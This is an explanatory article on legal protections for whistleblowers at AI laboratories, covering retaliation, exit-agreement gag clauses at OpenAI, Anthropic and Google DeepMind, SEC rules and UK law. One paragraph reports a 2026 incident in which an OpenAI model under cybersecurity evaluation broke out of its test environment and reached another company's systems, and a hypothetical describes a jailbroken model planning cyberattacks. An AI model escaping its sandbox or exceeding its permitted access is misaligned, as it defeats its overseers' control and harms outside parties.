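# Whistleblower protections for employees of AI laboratories

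## What does whistleblower protection mean at an AI laboratory?

Whistleblower protection is the set of rules that forbid employers from punishing someone for reporting wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work. The person who reports is a whistleblower, and a report covered by the rules is a protected disclosure. At an AI laboratory, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable AI models, the whistleblower is often a researcher or engineer who tests models before release. Outsiders see little of that work. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, most of what the public learns about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves.

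Nobody has good figures on how much staff reports help uncover problems in AI. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites figures from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. (Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, a non-profit that advises AI insiders and campaigns for stronger laws.) These figures apply only loosely to AI, because fraud leaves accounts and victims that a court can examine. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a better reason for protection: the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks.

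### Three audiences for a report

A worried engineer can report her concern to the company, a public authority or the public. Internal channels include her manager, a compliance team and an anonymous hotline. The authority might be a regulator, a state attorney general or the police. She could go public by contacting a journalist or a campaign group, or by posting on social media.

The law usually protects internal reports most readily and public ones least, mainly because of secrecy. An internal report keeps information inside the company and gives the employer a chance to fix the fault. A report to an authority sends information outside the company, but to officials who can keep it confidential. US trade secret law reflects this. A trade secret is information that has economic value because its owner keeps it secret, and disclosing one wrongfully can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. Since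 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring the rival's staff. Published details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. Even advocates of strong protection largely accept these concerns. Ganz and Koch note that international standards protect public disclosure when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed. But they call such protection unprecedented in the United States and do not recommend asking for it.

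The order usually holds, but not always. The 2005 text of section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which Justia reproduces, covered only disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency, so its wording did not cover an employee who had told only her manager. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, also covers disclosures to people with authority over the employee and to colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the violation.

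### What staff stand to lose

Retaliation is any harm an employer does to someone because of a report. It includes dismissal, punitive transfers, withheld promotions and bad references. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegations that the company gave pretexts for the dismissals and punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

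Most US employees work at will, which means either side may end the job at any time for any lawful reason. A laboratory can dismiss a safety tester because a new manager wants a different team, without having to prove that the decision was wise. Whistleblower law makes an exception by prohibiting the laboratory from dismissing her for making a protected report.

Employees of AI laboratories can have a lot of money at risk when they speak out, because laboratories pay staff partly in shares or share-like units. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, he risked losing his vested equity, the portion he had already earned. *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (Gantt) puts its value at about $1.7 million,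 while *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Two kinds of contract term can silence people without any dismissal. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing confidential information. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* carried an account by Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee, who wrote that under the company's sign-on agreements, staff could lose vested equity if it fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it rests on public facts. The clause in OpenAI's exit agreement would have barred former employees for life from criticising the company.

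### Four questions for any protection

Bommasani and colleagues sort whistleblower laws by who is eligible, which topics qualify and which reporting route the person must follow. They deliberately leave enforcement aside. For an employee deciding whether to speak, enforcement matters as much as the rest, so a usable test has four questions:

1. Who is covered? This is a law's personal scope. Employees usually fall within it. Contractors, unpaid advisers and outside testers often do not, although LawAI considers outside testers well placed to notice new risks.
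2. What may the report concern? This is the material scope. Some laws accept only violations of law, others also accept serious dangers.
3. To whom may the report go? A law may accept a regulator but not a journalist, or a manager but not a colleague at the next desk.
4. With what remedy? Typically the whistleblower can sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or the old job back. Ganz and Koch add two needs particular to AI laboratories: explicit compensation for lost equity, and temporary permission to stay in the country for staff whose visas depend on the job.

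A law adequately protects a whistleblower only if it covers the person, covers the subject of the report and provides a good remedy. An engineer cannot claim double back pay if the law does not cover the subject of the report, and a statute that covers many subjects does not help a contractor if it protects only employees.

Under a "reasonable belief" standard, a whistleblower does not have to be right. Ganz and Koch ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in equivalent circumstances, would have believed the same thing. At a laboratory, that means comparing her with another engineer looking at the same test results. This helps a specialist whose concern a layperson would not understand, but hurts one who ignored an innocent explanation that her peers would have seen. California's section 1102.5 uses a similar phrase, "reasonable cause to believe".

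The burden of proof determines who must prove why the employer acted. Employers rarely write down that they fired someone for a report, so the dispute is nearly always about motive. Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step standard. The whistleblower must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. The report need not have been the only or main reason. The employer can then defeat the claim only by showing with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

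Under this standard, the three employees dismissed in October would have to link their dismissal to a protected disclosure. OpenAI would then have to show convincingly that it would have fired them over sensitive information anyway. But their claims might fail earlier, on the third question. Balesni says that he never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, and that the company told him he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. Those organisations are neither his employer nor a public authority, so many statutes would not protect such conversations, whatever the company's motive.

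Timing can also shift the burden to the employer. Section 98.6 of the California Labor Code covers complaints about unpaid wages and other labour rights. It creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of the protected activity, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. Ganz and Koch want a 90-day presumption in AI whistleblower laws too.

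### Danger that breaks no law

AI staff most often run into trouble on the second question. Reasonable belief protects employees who are mistaken about whether their employer broke a law, but not those who know that no law applies. LawAI regards section 1102.5 as the most important existing statute for laboratory staff, because most companies that develop frontier models (the most capable ones) have their headquarters in California. It protects reports of violations of any local, state or federal law or regulation, which is generous by US standards, but it doesn't cover reports of dangerous conduct that is legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own published safety policy, which may create a clear risk without violating any law.

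The United States has some 60 federal whistleblower laws, according to attorney Stephen Kohn in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. Each covers a particular subject, such as meat safety, airline safety or securities fraud, and none is specific to AI. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) observed in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* that AI staff therefore had to rely on uneven state laws or try to present a safety concern as a securities matter.

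Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They consider it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. The warning would have been most useful before the break-in, when there was no violation to report.

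Lawyers assess the gap differently depending on whether they look at state or federal law. Kohn points out that courts in about 45 states recognise a public policy exception, a rule made by judges that bars dismissals which offend an established public policy. He thinks it should cover a developer with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact, even without proof of an actual violation. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, sees little protection in federal statutes unless the employee can fit the concern into an existing category, for example by showing that the company lied to investors about its risks. LawAI adds that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a court will apply the state exception to given facts. The exception will therefore not reassure an engineer much when she is deciding whether to speak, since only a lawsuit can confirm that it protects her.

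Some legislators have written the rule differently. Illinois protects employees who report in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses nearly the same words for government employees. The objection is that "danger" is a looser word than "violation", so a disgruntled employee might use it as cover for taking secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold would address this by limiting the protection to reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials. They accept that fears about highly speculative future harms would probably stay unprotected.

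### The "Right to Warn" letter

Laboratory staff drew wide public attention to the gap on 4 June 2024 with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed it, seven by name and six anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there at the time and had previously worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They added that confidentiality agreements allowed staff to raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault.

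They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by touching vested equity;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay safe;
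- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand goes furthest because it covers disclosures to the audience where legal protection is weakest. The signatories limited it by saying that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and regular question sessions with the board, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employees Want Protections to Speak Out on 'Serious Risks' of AI* (2024). Both are internal channels, so they did not meet the request for a route to regulators and independent experts.

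Law and company policy have both changed since then. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that protects some reports of catastrophic risk. Microsoft now promises staff anonymity and protection from retaliation in its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect reports of danger nationwide. It was still pending in autumn 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

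### An engineer with nothing illegal to report

A hypothetical case, adapted from one by Bullock and Arnold, illustrates the test. An engineer at a California laboratory finds that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), will plan and carry out cyberattacks. She estimates the likely damage at tens of millions of dollars. No rule forbids releasing such a model. Her manager thanks her, and the company adds safeguards that she considers easy to evade, then releases the model. She writes confidentially to a state agency, and the company fires her for it.

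Under section 1102.5, she passes the first question because she is an employee. Her job is to test models, but the statute applies whether or not disclosure is among her duties. She also passes the third question, because the statute lists both her manager and a government agency as recipients. On the fourth, the law offers remedies, including attorney's fees for an employee who wins, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

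She fails the second question because the statute requires reasonable cause to believe there is a violation, and she cannot name one, even though her belief in the danger is reasonable and may well be correct. After a disaster, a prosecutor might stretch some broad criminal law to fit the company's conduct, as Bullock and Arnold concede, but she has to act before one happens. California's rules also cover unsafe working conditions, according to CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a university notice to staff, but that category concerns the safety of employees, not the public. SB 53 probably would not protect her either, because her damage estimate is far below its billion-dollar threshold and she foresees no deaths.

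If her letter to the agency contained trade secrets, she would also lack federal immunity for disclosing them, because that immunity too depends on a suspected violation of law. The company could fire her and then sue her. If it had also told investors that the model passed its safety tests, she could have reported a suspected fraud, and both protections might have applied.

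## What have AI companies' contracts forbidden staff to say?

Since May 2024, staff and journalists have revealed contract terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that barred people from criticising the company. OpenAI's terms were the harshest because the company tied them to vested equity.

### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company, Aestas Management Company, LLC. Employees received these units, often years before they left, under an agreement with a condition that later caused trouble. Anyone leaving had to sign a release of claims within 60 days or lose even their vested units. Lawyers normally understand a release as a promise not to sue over past events, so an employee who noticed the condition had little reason to worry about it.

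The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who resigned went much further. They began with a short letter that confirmed the last day of work and repeated the 60-day condition, followed by the General Release. In return for signing the release, the employee kept only her vested units, which she had already earned.

In exchange, she released all past claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)", except those the law did not allow her to waive. She could still give information to any state or federal agency, but she waived her right to any money an agency might recover on her behalf.

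The non-disparagement clause had no end date. It barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if she made them "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It covered statements about OpenAI and its officers, directors, shareholders and lawyers. Its wording did not exempt true statements. The clause made exceptions for rights that no contract can waive and for obeying a court or agency order, though she had to notify OpenAI's HR department of any such order.

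Another paragraph required her to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". She could show them to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them talked. Vox, the news site that broke the story, wrote that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it", as quoted by Futurism. That reading is stricter than the wording, which mentions only the "terms and monetary settlement amount". At least one person who had signed also read it strictly, and didn't mention the agreement until OpenAI gave him permission.

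If OpenAI proved a breach, it could claim all its damages, with no cap, and take back the equity. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser normally paid the winner's legal fees. Signing let an employee keep equity that she would otherwise lose after 60 days, but she could still lose it years later if she criticised the company.

Gizmodo reports that OpenAI gave some employees only a week, rather than 60 days, to accept the terms or forfeit their equity. According to Vox, when staff resisted, the company also raised the prospect of excluding them from tender offers, the occasional events in which they can sell their units. Because OpenAI is a private company, a former employee who is excluded may own units worth millions on paper and have almost no way to sell them.

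Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign in April 2024, estimated that the equity he was giving up would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI on the basis of public facts and to tell people what the company had asked him to sign, though the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him.

### What OpenAI withdrew, and how

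Vox published its first report in mid-May 2024. On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which he also called the provision an embarrassment and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, according to a Vox passage quoted by Hasnain, who keeps a public reading log.

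Company documents make these explanations harder to accept. Kwon's name is on the exit letter, which states the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. Business Insider reports that Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023 and that, according to Vox, these gave OpenAI sweeping powers over staff equity. His signature shows that he approved the documents, though he may not have read every clause. In an April 2025 court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov alleged that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and his claim is not a court finding.

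OpenAI backed down on 23 May, writing to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. The main exception was mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

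For a while, outsiders could not tell how many people had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from about a week later, estimated that over 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being free of them. The post proposed a workaround based on the "warrant canary", a notice that a company keeps on its website until it receives a secret government order. Former staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, making the others' silence more conspicuous.

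Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story for Vox, replied that the number was misleading because most people did not want to announce their release. About half a dozen former employees she knew from her reporting had told her that OpenAI had released them, and nobody had contacted her to say otherwise. She added that those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email, but OpenAI released them when they asked. Her sample was small, but OpenAI had not chosen it, and it is better evidence than a count of public statements. OpenAI probably released nearly everyone it had promised to release.

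Some of the emails OpenAI sent to release former employees said that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Others released the person only from the provisions against disparagement and solicitation (luring away staff or customers). Both sides had to sign a document to change the agreement. One former employee, by then at the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that the legal status of an email from OpenAI alone was therefore unclear.

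### The complaint to the SEC

The dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments, that summer. *The Washington Post* reported on 13 July 2024 that whistleblowers had written to the SEC's chair and asked him to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that:

- the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
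- staff needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities;
- staff had to keep secret the very agreements that contained these terms;
- staff had to waive the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

If true, this could breach SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede reports to the commission.

The text of the General Release supports the complaint only in part. It makes the agreement confidential and requires former employees to get written consent from the chief operating officer before disclosing any proprietary information, a broad term that covers the company's "policies", "practices" and "philosophies". The paragraph on consent has no exception for regulators, but an earlier paragraph states that nothing in the release prevents an employee from giving information to a federal agency, and OpenAI could rely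 on that. It is less clear whether employees also waive SEC whistleblower awards. The waiver covers money that an agency recovers on the employee's behalf, while an SEC award is a share of a penalty that the agency collects for the public. A lawyer might conclude that employees could still collect the award, but an employee reading the release without legal advice could easily conclude the opposite. The complaint also concerned other agreements, such as the ones staff signed on joining, which may have been worded differently.

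OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, and no outcome of the complaint is publicly known as of autumn 2026.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

The OpenAI affair led people to ask whether other laboratories did the same. One Anthropic employee wrote that he had reread his contract and found no such clause. Others pointed out that this proved little, because OpenAI's clause appeared only in the papers for departing employees, not in the employment contract.

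In early July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed on the forum LessWrong that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and also in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never linked these terms to vested equity. This matters because severance is money offered on top of what an employee has already earned, so an Anthropic employee who refused to sign lost that payment but kept her vested equity.

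McCandlish conceded that routinely using such terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and said the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against former employees who wanted to raise safety concerns. He did not extend that promise to criticism of pay or management, for example, which can be hard to separate from safety concerns. A complaint that managers rush their testers, for example, is about both management and safety.

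Anthropic's founders, several of whom left OpenAI to start the company, may have been under a similar restriction. In the discussion of the canaries proposal, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, guessed that OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses referred mainly to them. Piper also thought this likely.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Two years later, a similar clause became public in Britain. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left Google DeepMind at the start of October 2026 over Google's military work. On 21 October he published a non-disparagement clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it "forbids any criticism forever", and it contained no exemption for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Kirsch said he had raised the clause in a formal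 protected disclosure in September, before he left, and that nothing had changed.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind over the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). The next day she told the BBC that in principle she was not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that "people are scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk". Kirsch similarly wrote that staff feared speaking about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts, as Paul (2026) reports in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*.

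Her interview prompted colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where a few posted an emoji reading "1984". *The Washington Post* also reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, so the evidence that the clause was in use goes beyond the accounts of Kirsch and Liguori. Nobody has published how many staff signed it, and the reports do not mention any link to equity.

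A Google spokesperson first responded that employees had dedicated channels for raising concerns and that company policy prohibited retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. These measures did not help Liguori or Kirsch, who had left and wanted to speak publicly. On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires and removed the part of the clause that applied after employment ended.

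New hires can criticise Google after they leave, but not while they work there. People who signed earlier still have the lifetime clause in their contracts, and the only change for them is the executive's statement that Google will not use it. Google did not say whether it would amend those contracts, a step the employees say would give them legal certainty. As of early November 2026, no further change was publicly known.

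Part of the clause may be unenforceable in Britain because section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a term to the extent that it purports to prevent a protected disclosure. One of the employees who spoke to the *Post* doubted that Google could enforce the ban, but said, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

### Why an unenforced clause still deters

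None of the three companies appears to have sued anyone for breaking one of these clauses, and Altman says OpenAI never took anyone's equity. That may be because the clauses were harmless, or because they deterred staff from speaking so well that the companies never had to enforce them.

An employee has to pay a lawyer to find out whether a clause binds her, and the lawyer can usually give only a probability. OpenAI's terms made the uncertainty worse. They were secret, so former staff could not discuss them with each other. Private arbitration would also have kept any ruling out of public view, so other former employees could not have learned from one person's win. The company would decide whether to make an example of someone, so it could keep its critics uncertain at no cost.

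People who signed have given mixed accounts. The former employee at METR said that fear of financial penalties had never affected any decision, and that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would have been "totally against OpenAI's interests". This person had assumed that the clause did not cover fair, factual criticism, and was influenced more by wanting a reputation for keeping promises, so that laboratories would go on sharing confidential information. Hilton thought some people might have felt quite constrained, while others might never have noticed the clause among the other terms.

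The METR employee also named restraints that would remain without any non-disparagement clause. Confidentiality agreements already cover anything an employee learned inside the company, so the clause adds something only when the criticism rests on public information. Laboratories can also become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Criticism of OpenAI after it withdrew its terms fits this account. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, among them Kokotajlo, who accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build general AI. The charge was serious but general, and confidentiality is a likely reason he did not give details.

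This testimony comes only from people who felt able to speak. Anyone the clause still frightened would be missing from the discussion, so the testimony can't show that the clause had little effect. A secret clause also deprives outsiders of information, even if no former employee feels gagged. The canaries proposal noted that former OpenAI staff held senior posts in government AI institutes and in organisations that test AI models. Hilton replied that such jobs rarely involve criticising a particular company. But when an official who used to work at OpenAI says nothing bad about it, the public needs to know whether she has no criticism or has promised not to voice it. The public can't tell if the clause is secret, even when the official herself has forgotten it exists.

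### One employee's choice in numbers

A hypothetical example shows the financial pressure. An engineer whose wealth consists of $2 million in vested equity and $400,000 in savings leaves a laboratory. She wants to publish a critical essay based on public facts, which will earn her nothing. The company offers her an exit agreement like OpenAI's. She considers refusing it, but she does not know whether the company would then cancel her equity.

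If she puts the chance at 5%, her expected loss is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. But that understates the problem, because the equity is most of what she owns. A common way to model this is logarithmic utility, which assumes that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. If W is her total wealth, E the equity and p the chance of losing it, the most she would pay to be rid of the risk is

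W − W^(1−p) × (W − E)^p.

With W at $2.4 million, E at $2 million and p at 5%, this comes to about $206,000, roughly twice the expected loss. A colleague with the same $2 million in equity and $10.4 million in other assets would pay about $109,000.

| Chance that the company cancels the equity | Expected loss | What the engineer would pay to avoid the risk | What her richer colleague would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
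| 20% | $400,000 | $723,000 | $429,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $206,000 | $109,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $43,000 | $22,000 |

She could instead sign, keep the equity and publish the essay anyway. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company brings a claim and a 25% chance that it then wins, so her overall chance of losing is 1.25%. If she loses, she forfeits the $2 million and pays $300,000 for her own lawyers and $500,000 for the company's, a total of $2.8 million before any damages. Her expected loss is only $35,000, but she has $2.4 million, so losing would bankrupt her.

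She loses nothing by signing and staying silent. Her essay would almost entirely benefit other people, so even a small personal loss may be enough to stop her. The expected loss depends on how likely she thinks the company is to use the forfeiture term, and someone who trusts the company might put that chance close to zero. Altman's public promise in May 2024 must have lowered the estimate for many people. Even at 1%, though, the engineer would pay $43,000 to be rid of the risk. Removing the term from the contract would eliminate that risk, and it would cost nothing to a company that never intends to use it.

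## Which of these contract terms does the law override?

An engineer may be afraid to break terms in her exit agreement that no court would enforce. Neither the United States nor Britain bans NDAs or non-disparagement clauses outright, but several rules each stop contracts from restricting one kind of conversation. The rest of the clause usually stays in force, so she needs to know which rule covers the conversation she wants to have.

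### Reports to the SEC

Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a communication breaks the rule. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

A company can break the rule with a clause it never enforces. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC acted against KBR, an engineering contractor. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement warning that they could be disciplined or dismissed for discussing their interviews without its legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting, but KBR still paid $130,000.

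In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that left staff free to report but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC pays these awards, worth 10 to 30% of the money it collects, when penalties in a case exceed $1 million. It reasoned that taking away the award discourages people from reporting. The waiver in OpenAI's exit papers was narrower, so a case against OpenAI would have been harder to make.

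That same month the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had refused to pay departing staff their deferred compensation until they declared that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. A laboratory does something similar when it makes vested equity conditional on a signature.

Only the SEC can enforce the rule. An employee can report a clause to the commission, or argue in her own defence that a court should not enforce it, but she can't sue the company for breaking the rule. The rule also covers only securities law. If a laboratory told investors that a model had passed a safety test it actually failed, an engineer may tell the SEC even if her contract forbids it. But she may have no securities violation to report if the laboratory told investors nothing about the test.

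### Trade secrets disclosed in confidence

An engineer's best evidence is often a trade secret, such as test results or a description of how a model works. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, at section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, protects any individual, including a contractor or consultant, who discloses a secret in one of two ways:

- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law;
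- in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

The employee can reach the official indirectly, for example through her lawyer. If the company retaliates and she sues, she may also use the secret in the lawsuit, as long as she keeps it out of the public file.

The immunity covers only disclosures made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and that purpose can be disputed in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken company documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. A company can therefore still sue a whistleblower, who then has to show that she qualifies. That will be easier if she took only the documents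 she needed for her report.

The immunity covers liability under trade secret law but does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract, so a company might sue over the same documents under the NDA. It also doesn't excuse opening files without authorisation. The only officials it covers are federal, state and local ones, so an engineer in San Francisco who sent a secret to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not rely on it.

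Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer in it to a policy that describes the immunity. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee, but it cannot recover its legal fees or extra damages for wilful misconduct under the Act.

### Talking about working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In *McLaren Macomb*, decided in February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board considered a Michigan hospital that had offered 11 furloughed workers severance agreements barring them from disparaging the hospital or revealing the terms. The Board held that an employer breaks the law by offering an agreement with such broad terms, even if nobody signs it.

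The decision has weakened since then. In September 2024 a federal appeals court agreed that the hospital had broken the law but declined to endorse the Board's wider reasoning. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases it prosecutes, withdrew the guidance that staff should apply the decision broadly. For most of 2025 the Board had too few members to decide cases. *McLaren Macomb* was still its precedent at the start of 2026, but a Board with new members can overrule it.

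Two limits matter more at an AI laboratory. First, the Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others, and the courts exclude managers who shape company policy. The head of a safety team would probably not be covered. Second, the Act protects speech only when it concerns employees' own working lives. Testers who complain together that release deadlines force them to work through the night have a strong claim to protection, even if they talk to a newspaper. A lone researcher who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon is probably not protected, because her warning concerns the public.

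A covered employee has six months to file a charge with the Board. The Board can order the company to withdraw the clause and tell staff about the order, but it can't impose a fine.

### Harassment and other unlawful acts

The Speak Out Act became law in December 2022, after the #MeToo movement exposed how companies used NDAs to hide sexual harassment. In a dispute about sexual harassment or assault, courts may not enforce an NDA or non-disparagement clause that the person agreed to before the dispute arose. Such a clause is therefore unenforceable if it was in a hiring contract, but can still be enforceable if it was in a later settlement. The Act does not protect employees who want to talk about model safety.

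California goes further. Its Code of Civil Procedure prevents a settlement from hiding the facts of a harassment, discrimination or related retaliation claim once someone has filed it with a court or agency, though the parties may keep the amount secret. Under the Government Code, a company may not use a separation agreement to stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, which include "any other conduct" that she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The company must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI reportedly gave some staff a week, which would barely meet that requirement.

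The Government Code rule doesn't limit whom she may tell, so it might protect a conversation with a journalist. But it belongs to the state's anti-discrimination law, and a court could decide that a misleading statement to investors is not an unlawful act "in the workplace". The rule also leaves companies free to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve such acts. (SB 53 has its own ban on contracts that silence covered employees.)

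### Section 43J in Britain

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer, including a settlement, that purports to prevent her from making a protected disclosure. It also covers former workers. No regulator checks contracts for such terms, so a worker would normally raise section 43J as a defence if the company sued or threatened to sue.

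UK whistleblower law suits AI staff better than any of the American rules in one respect, because an engineer in London can make a protected disclosure about a dangerous model without identifying a broken law. According to IBTimes UK, the worker must reasonably believe that her information is in the public interest and tends to show one of several failures, including dangers to health and safety.

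Section 43J protects disclosures of information, though, and much criticism is opinion. If Andreas Kirsch, who left Google DeepMind over its parent company's military work, had evidence that a system was unsafe, Google's lifetime clause could not stop him from reporting it through a route that the Act accepts. The section would probably not protect his view that Google should not work for armed forces. Even disclosures of information must meet strict conditions under British law if they are made to the press.

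### What a company can still enforce

In the United States, a laboratory can generally enforce an NDA against someone who gives a genuine trade secret to a newspaper, because the immunity covers only disclosures made in confidence. The company can ask a court to forbid further disclosure and award damages, which can be large because a secret usually loses its legal protection once it is public. A former employee who relies only on public facts has more freedom to speak, unless she also signed a non-disparagement clause.

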